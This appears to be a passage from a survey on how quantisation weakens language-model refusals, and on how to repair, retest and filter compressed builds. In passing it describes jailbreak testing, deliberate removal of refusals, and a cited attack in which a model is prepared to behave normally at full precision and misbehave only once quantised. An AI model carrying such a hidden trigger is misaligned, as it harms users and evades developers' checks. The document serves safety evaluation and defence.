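| Method | Formats tested | Cost for a 7B or 8B model | Simple alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order refinement | W4A16, W4A4 | 2.5 minutes, after 19 minutes of safety training | Ten more ordinary training steps | Refinement had lower attack success |
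| Critical weight protection | 4-bit AWQ | 11.2 bits per weight | Plain 8-bit build | The 8-bit build was usually closer to the original, and smaller |
| Contrastive loss | W4A4 | 4 extra minutes | The same tool with its usual loss | Gained 0.3 to 2.6 points on a multiple-choice test |
| Q-realign | 8-bit weights and activations | Up to 40 minutes | Other defences at 16 bits | Harmful replies averaged 7.6%, compared with 12.7% for the best alternative |
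| Q-resafe | Several, from 2 to 8 bits | 1.2 GPU hours | Ordinary preference training | Similar safety in a third of the time or less |

Q-realign and Q-resafe are the most comparable, because both repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on harmful data and used AdvBench requests. After Q-realign, 11.0% of replies were still harmful when a fifth of the training data had been harmful. After Q-resafe, the figure was 13.5% for a model trained on ten harmful examples. The amount of harmful data, the precision and the scoring all differed, so these results don't show which method is better. Both repaired models were still much less safe than the original.

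Several methods did well on requests outside the data used to fit them. Liu and colleagues trained on one data set and tested on HarmBench, and Al Hakim and colleagues scored weights on English requests and tested in Korean and Arabic. Chen and colleagues varied the sampling settings and tried a system prompt demanding obedience. These checks are useful, but none involves an attacker who searches for prompts that work on the repaired build.

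No outside group seems to have repeated any of the five methods in full. Al Hakim and colleagues tested part of Q-resafe. They reimplemented its SNIP score and used it to choose which weights to protect in Llama-3.1-8B, but did not test Q-resafe's training. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse, SNIP gave lower attack success than Al Hakim and colleagues' own score at all three levels of protection (3.4% to 4.0%, compared with 4.3% to 5.1%). On HEx-PHI, it gave higher attack success at all three.

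Quantising to 8 bits is a strong alternative when memory allows, because it needs no safety data and rarely changes refusal much, but the file is nearly twice as large as a 4-bit one. Refinement, the contrastive loss and Q-resafe's training keep the build small, so they could help people who can't fit an 8-bit model. Adding a fraction of a bit is less dependable, as Kaya's build with some layers at 6 bits showed.

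### Whether a repair carries over to another build

A repair fitted to one build may not suit another, because their rounding errors can push refusal in opposite directions. Suppose the original model refuses a borderline request by a margin of 3, and rounding in one build lowers the margin to −1, so that build complies. A repair that adds 4 restores the original margin. If rounding in another build had raised the margin to 4, the same repair would raise it to 8, and that build might start refusing harmless requests that look similar.

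Q-resafe's training and the settings learned by Q-realign or the contrastive loss are specific to one build. A developer can repeat the procedure for each new build but can't assume it will work equally well.

Extra safety training on the full-precision model is more likely to carry over to quantised builds. If it widens the margins of refusals, they should withstand many different rounding errors. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training lowered attack success in both the W4A16 and W4A4 builds of Llama. The additional gain from refinement was less consistent. Measured by refusal phrases, refining all of Llama's layers lowered attack success from 13.7% to 8.3% under W4A16 but raised it from 31.7% to 33.3% under W4A4.

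*MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places a separate filter in front of the quantised model. The filter compares each prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests, and a small classifier then passes or blocks the prompt. Because the filter doesn't use the model's weights, it works the same way for every build. However, it doesn't change how the quantised model itself refuses, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

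## Testing and releasing compressed models

Repairs and safety test results for one build may not apply to another. If a build accidentally refuses less than its original, this makes little difference to someone who has the model's weights and wants harmful answers, because that person can remove the safety training on purpose. It matters more to businesses, schools and hobbyists who deploy the build in good faith, and to the people who use their products.

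### Is accidental loss a minor problem?

Developers of open models already plan for people to remove refusals deliberately, which is a good reason to think that losing some refusals through compression is a minor problem. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could train the two open-weight models to stop refusing, and that OpenAI couldn't then revoke access. OpenAI trained private versions of the larger model to comply with unsafe requests and to do better at biology and cybersecurity tasks. Even these versions did not reach its threshold for "High" capability. If a developer judges a model safe enough to release even with its refusals removed, losing a few points of refusal rate by rounding the weights can't make the worst case worse.

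But that argument covers only people who hold the weights. Someone using a website that runs a 4-bit build can type prompts but can't edit the model, so a build that complies with more jailbreaks gives that person harmful replies they couldn't get before. Weaker refusal can also hurt users who aren't trying to misuse the model, such as a teenager asking about self-harm. Small increases in compliance also add up. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, a rise of 3 percentage points means 300 more harmful replies.

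The two views concern different risks. For catastrophic misuse, a model's abilities matter more than its refusals, and quantisation matters mainly because it makes the model cheaper to run. The safety of ordinary products depends on how the build people use behaves.

### From the developer to the application

That build has often passed through several hands, as one version of Google's Gemma 4 31B shows:

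1. Google trained the chat model and published a version prepared for 4-bit rounding, with its weights still unrounded.
2. A third party rounded those weights to 4 bits for Apple computers and published the result as *Gemma4 31B QAT Q4*.
3. An application called R.E.V.I.S. uses that build as its engine.

The compressed build's page refers readers to Google's pages for evaluation information, but those evaluations can't cover rounding that someone else did later. An application may then use its own system prompt, temperature and cache format, any of which can change whether the model refuses.

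Another converter, Nekochu, put a Google version of the same model into NF4. Google had prepared that version for a different 4-bit format, Q4_0, so Nekochu warned users about the mismatch and expects the model's tolerance of rounding to carry over only partly.

Large companies also convert other developers' models. NVIDIA (2026) published a build of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the original's weights were already in MXFP4. NVIDIA converted these to its own NVFP4 format and rounded some 16-bit attention weights to 8 bits. It compared the build with the original on six benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use, none of which measures refusal. All six scores stayed within 0.8 points of the original's.

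NVIDIA's recommended serving command sets the attention cache to 8 bits, so an operator who copies it changes the cache as well as the weights. NVIDIA tells developers to run further tests for their own uses, which leaves them to check refusal.

Others compress the same model further. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* stores most of its weights at about 2.5 bits each so that it fits on a single server with eight graphics processors. Even when a developer releases a model at 4 bits, people may run a more compressed version.

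### The argument about inherited evaluations

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that compressed builds are treated as evaluated when only another version of the model was tested. An evaluation is valid only for the version tested, so a certificate that doesn't state the model's numerical precision may describe a different version from the one users receive. Ferrara wants evaluations to name the deployed configuration, include open-ended questions and cover more than one language.

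The article draws on Ferrara's bias benchmark, which mainly uses 320 open-ended requests in eight languages to test whether a model introduces stereotypes unprompted. One request asks whether to enforce a strict schedule at a workshop held in both Lisbon and Havana. Ferrara also ran standard short tests on Qwen3.6-27B, the model that kept refusing harmful requests in every quantised build. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest stayed near 33% across those builds, and it chose the unbiased answer to ambiguous multiple-choice questions about 97% of the time.

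The open-ended results were much worse. The table gives the share of replies containing a stereotype on the main probe and on CEB, a separate bias benchmark with about 960 items per build.

| Test and judge | 4-bit build | 2- to 3-bit build | 1-bit build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe, judge from the same model family | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Main probe, independent judge | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
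| CEB, judge from the same model family | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |
| CEB, independent judge | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |

These figures show that a model can pass refusal and multiple-choice tests while often producing stereotypes unprompted. They are weaker evidence that quantisation causes this, because the independent judge's scores start at 4 bits and so don't show whether the full-precision model does the same. The rise from 23.8% to 26.7% on the main probe could also easily be due to chance.

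CEB gives better evidence of an effect at very low precision. Its independent score rose by 9.5 points between the 4-bit and 2- to 3-bit builds. Ferrara describes the 1-bit build as a separately constructed model, so it is a less fair comparison. A screen of five model families found no clear change in any of them between 8 and 2 bits, but the independent judge scored only 60 replies per build. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a slight rise in stereotypes in generated text, especially under heavy compression, although toxicity could fall.

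In the benchmark paper, Ferrara found that precision labels overstate how much a build has been compressed by 11% to 40%, because a "4-bit" file used 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" file used 2.8. Ferrara's article mistakenly states that the labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14, an error that matters for documentation. Those figures are evidently the compression ratios, since 16 divided by 5.2 is about 3 and 16 divided by 1.13 is about 14.

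Naming the tested configuration is worthwhile regardless of these numbers. A developer can record the file, format and serving settings with almost no effort, and without that record nobody can tell whether a test applies to a given build.

### What developers report

Some developers now avoid part of the problem with quantisation-aware training, such as LLM-QAT, which simulates the rounding during training. If they use it in the stage that teaches refusal, the model learns to refuse at the precision people will use.

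OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, and according to NVIDIA, training included this rounding from supervised fine-tuning onwards. An earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also had 4-bit weights, and Moonshot AI called the resulting speed-up "lossless", referring to general quality rather than refusal.

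The safety reports are less specific about precision. OpenAI gives detailed results, including that 96% to 99% of replies to a set of known jailbreaks were not unsafe. It calls these results the models' "default performance", which distinguishes them from results for the versions it trained to misbehave. The tests probably used the 4-bit weights, since OpenAI trained and released the models that way, but it doesn't confirm this in the safety tables. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA lists the properties of the testing data as undisclosed.

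Google publishes its own 4-bit builds. On the page for one of them, *gemma 3 27b it qat q4 0 gguf*, Google reports "minimal policy violations" across all sizes of Gemma 3 but doesn't state the numerical precision of the models it tested. Google tested only in English, a significant gap given the larger losses that Al Hakim and colleagues found in Korean and Arabic. The benchmark tables on the same page are for the pre-trained models, before chat training or 4-bit rounding.

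Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, from June 2026, announced newer builds, including one for phones. The phone format stores parts of the model at 2 bits, fixes the activation scales in advance and compresses the attention cache. Each of these techniques has been associated with lost refusals or broken replies in at least one model. Google trained the model to tolerate the format, so the model may avoid these problems, but the announcement covers only quality, speed and memory.

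None of the audits described so far tested whether including quantisation-aware training in the original safety training preserves refusal. This approach is sensible and should make the developer's own tests more relevant, but its benefit becomes uncertain once a third party converts the model to another format.

### Does the law treat quantisation as a modification?

A third party that only rounds a model's weights probably does not become a provider under the EU AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, a change counts as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

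Ordinary quantisation falls far below that threshold. Running an 8-billion-parameter model over 128 calibration passages of 2,048 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³, more than a hundred million times as many. Because the threshold measures computation and not changes in behaviour, a quantised model could stop refusing many requests without coming near it.

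When a developer makes a 4-bit version of its own model, its existing duties as provider continue to apply because, under the guidelines, later work by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. The law doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a 4-bit release would count. Someone who only quantises another developer's model would normally fall outside the law, which applies to those who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Few open-weight models are likely to reach that figure. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion parameters per token and would need about 160 trillion tokens of pre-training.

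SB 53 also mainly covers catastrophic risks, not everyday refusals. Neither law clearly requires a third party to retest refusal after converting a model, so in practice retesting is up to whoever deploys the converted model.

### A test for one build

A deployer can run a useful check with public prompts and a judge model. The aim is to compare the build with its original while changing nothing else:

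1. Choose the prompts and the largest acceptable shift before seeing any results. Include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, in the languages that users speak.
2. Run the original, the build and an 8-bit control in the same program, with the same chat template and system prompt. Fix any date that the template inserts.
3. Use greedy decoding, and let the replies finish. In Kaya's study, the judge and human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies cut off by the length limit but only 12.9% of complete ones.
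4. Label all the replies with the same judge, without telling it which build wrote them. Check the flips by hand, along with a random sample of the other replies.
5. Calculate the net shift and its interval separately for harmful and harmless prompts.
6. Repeat the comparison with the actual serving settings, including the temperature, the cache format and any rounding of activations.

If u replies become harmful and v stop being harmful among n prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the net shift is

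(u − v)/n ± 1.96 × √(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

Suppose a test of 500 harmful prompts gives these results:

| Comparison with the original | Became harmful | Stopped being harmful | Net shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit control | 20 | 18 | +0.4 points | −2.0 to +2.8 |
| 4-bit build | 48 | 27 | +4.2 points | +0.8 to +7.6 |

The 4-bit build has probably become less safe, and the shift could be larger than 5 points. A deployer who set 5 points as the limit shouldn't approve it on this evidence. In the control, the original and an almost unrounded copy gave similar rates, even though 38 labels changed.

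If the control had shifted by 10 points, the set-up would be the first thing to check, because 8-bit rounding rarely changes refusal that much. Smaller shifts can be due to chance. The jailbreak compliance rate of one of Kaya's 8-bit builds was 2.8 points lower than its original's, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

Models released at 4 bits may have no 16-bit original, so they need a different control. The released 4-bit version becomes the baseline, and an exact conversion of its weights to 16 bits can serve as the control.

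The harmless prompts in a test need to include some that look suspicious. When Kaya tested harmless requests written like jailbreaks, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B refused more of them than the original model did, but the refusal rate for Qwen3-4B's build was 8.6 points lower than the original's. On XSTest's plainly worded safe requests, the refusal rate for Qwen2.5-3B's build was 6.4 points lower, though that change wasn't significant after correction.

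It is easy to skip testing a compressed model with the server and sampling settings that users will get, because greedy decoding gives cleaner comparisons. But a test at temperature 0 with a 16-bit cache is weak evidence of how a service running at temperature 1 with an 8-bit cache will behave. With sampling, several replies per prompt give a steadier estimate of the refusal rate. The confidence interval should then come from resampling whole prompts, because replies to the same prompt aren't independent.

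Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* that someone can also prepare a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only once quantised. This is another reason to test the final build.

### How many prompts are needed

The formula for the smallest detectable shift can be rearranged to give the number of prompts:

number of prompts ≈ 7.84 × flip rate / shift²

To detect a 5-percentage-point shift when 15% of labels flip, a tester needs 2.8² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 prompts. With a shift of that size, about 47 replies would typically become harmful and 23 would stop being harmful.

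A flip rate of 15% is realistic for 4-bit builds near the refusal boundary. Kaya found rates of 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% in three models when supplying the start of a compliant reply. Those rates would require about 560, 580 and 250 prompts. Other aims need different numbers, again assuming that 15% of labels flip:

| Aim | Prompts |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift | 470 |
| 90% chance of detecting a 5-point shift | 630 |
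| 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift | 1,310 |
| 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point shift with an imperfect judge | 840 |
| 80% chance of showing that the shift is within 5 points either way, if there is none | 510 |

The imperfect judge is the one from the earlier example, which would shrink a true shift of 5 points to 3.75.

The last row is the most relevant for someone who wants to approve a build. Kaya counts two builds as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies within 5 points of zero, so failing to find a significant shift isn't enough.

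Harmless prompts can be harder to collect than harmful ones. XSTest's 250 safe prompts and the 210 harmless jailbreak-style requests that Kaya took from WildJailbreak total 460, just short of 470, but refusal rates can shift differently on the two sets. With the 210 requests alone and a 15% flip rate, a test could reliably detect only shifts of about 7.5 percentage points or more.

Small models are fairly quick and inexpensive to test. Testing three versions of a model on three sets of 470 prompts takes 4,230 replies. Kadadekar generated 48,603 safety replies in about 35 hours of graphics-processor time, a rate at which 4,230 would take roughly three hours. Labelling 11,470 replies with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $25, so labelling 4,230 would cost around $9. A model as large as Kimi K3 would cost far more to test, though it would also cost far more to deploy.

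### Can a cheaper check replace the test?

Kadadekar proposes a screen that looks at how a build words its refusals. The refusal template stability index compares four features with the original: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how varied the openings are overall, and the average length of a refusal. It combines them as

index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

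Each φ measures how much one feature changed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the builds studied. Each weight w is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high. Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, and its refusals grew by 68 tokens on average.

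The index flagged all ten of Kadadekar's dangerous builds for direct safety testing and placed 23 of the 45 quantised builds in the low-risk group. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out each build in turn and recalculated the weights. The best single feature flagged nine of the ten dangerous builds.

These results may overstate how well the index works. Kadadekar identified the dangerous builds with a keyword detector, which can miss refusals that are worded unusually. The index measures unusual wording, so it will flag builds on which the detector fails, whether or not they have stopped refusing. Seven of the ten also ran in a different program from their originals, so the index may partly reflect that difference.

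In the published comparison, the change in refusal rate caught only eight of the ten dangerous builds, even though a build counts as dangerous only if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. The comparison probably used a different measure of refusal from the one in the definition.

The index also saves little work. A tester must still generate replies to harmful prompts from both versions and pick out the refusals, and by then the refusal rate is easy to calculate. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index for other judges, larger models or other languages, and doesn't treat a low score as proof of safety. The index is most useful for flagging a build whose refusals have changed style, so that someone reads them.

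Kadadekar also suggests Q5_K_M, a 5-bit GGUF format, as a "conservative review floor", below which each model needs extra caution. None of the six Q5_K_M builds failed Kadadekar's checks, compared with one of six Q4_K_M builds. That one failure is the only evidence for setting the floor at 5 bits rather than 4, because the largest change in refusal by the judge's labels was 2.7 points in both formats, too small to distinguish from noise with 220 prompts.

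Kaya's advice to use 8 bits where memory allows has better support, because most other audits also found little change at that precision. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8.5 GB at 8 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits, so many laptops can run either. The advice doesn't help people whose devices can't hold the larger file or whose model was released only at 4 bits. It also covers only the weights, so an operator who chooses an 8-bit build still has to check the cache settings.

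Defaults like these are useful for choosing which build to test first, but they can't replace the test.

### Separate filters

A deployer can also add filters that don't depend on the model's refusals. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each reply before it reaches the user. OpenAI says that some developers will need such safeguards to match the protection in its own products, and Google gives similar advice for Gemma.

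Output filters reduce the effect of a change in refusal. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests a day and the original model gives harmful replies to 20 of them. A filter that catches 80% of harmful replies lets four through. If quantisation raises the number of harmful replies to 25, the filter lets five through, so users receive one extra harmful reply a day instead of five.

The main drawback is false alarms. If the same filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, it blocks about 1,000 of them a day while stopping 16 to 20 harmful ones. Setting it to block less would let more harmful replies through.

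Using both an input filter and an output filter helps when they fail on different prompts. A jailbreak that disguises a request may get past the input filter but still produce an answer that the output filter recognises. If each filter independently caught 80% of jailbreaks, only 4% would get past both, but real filters probably miss some of the same ones. Many filters are language models, so a deployer who quantises a filter should test the quantised version too.

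Filters are most useful in hosted services, because users there can't switch them off. When someone runs a compressed model on a laptop, the model's own refusals may be the only safeguard.
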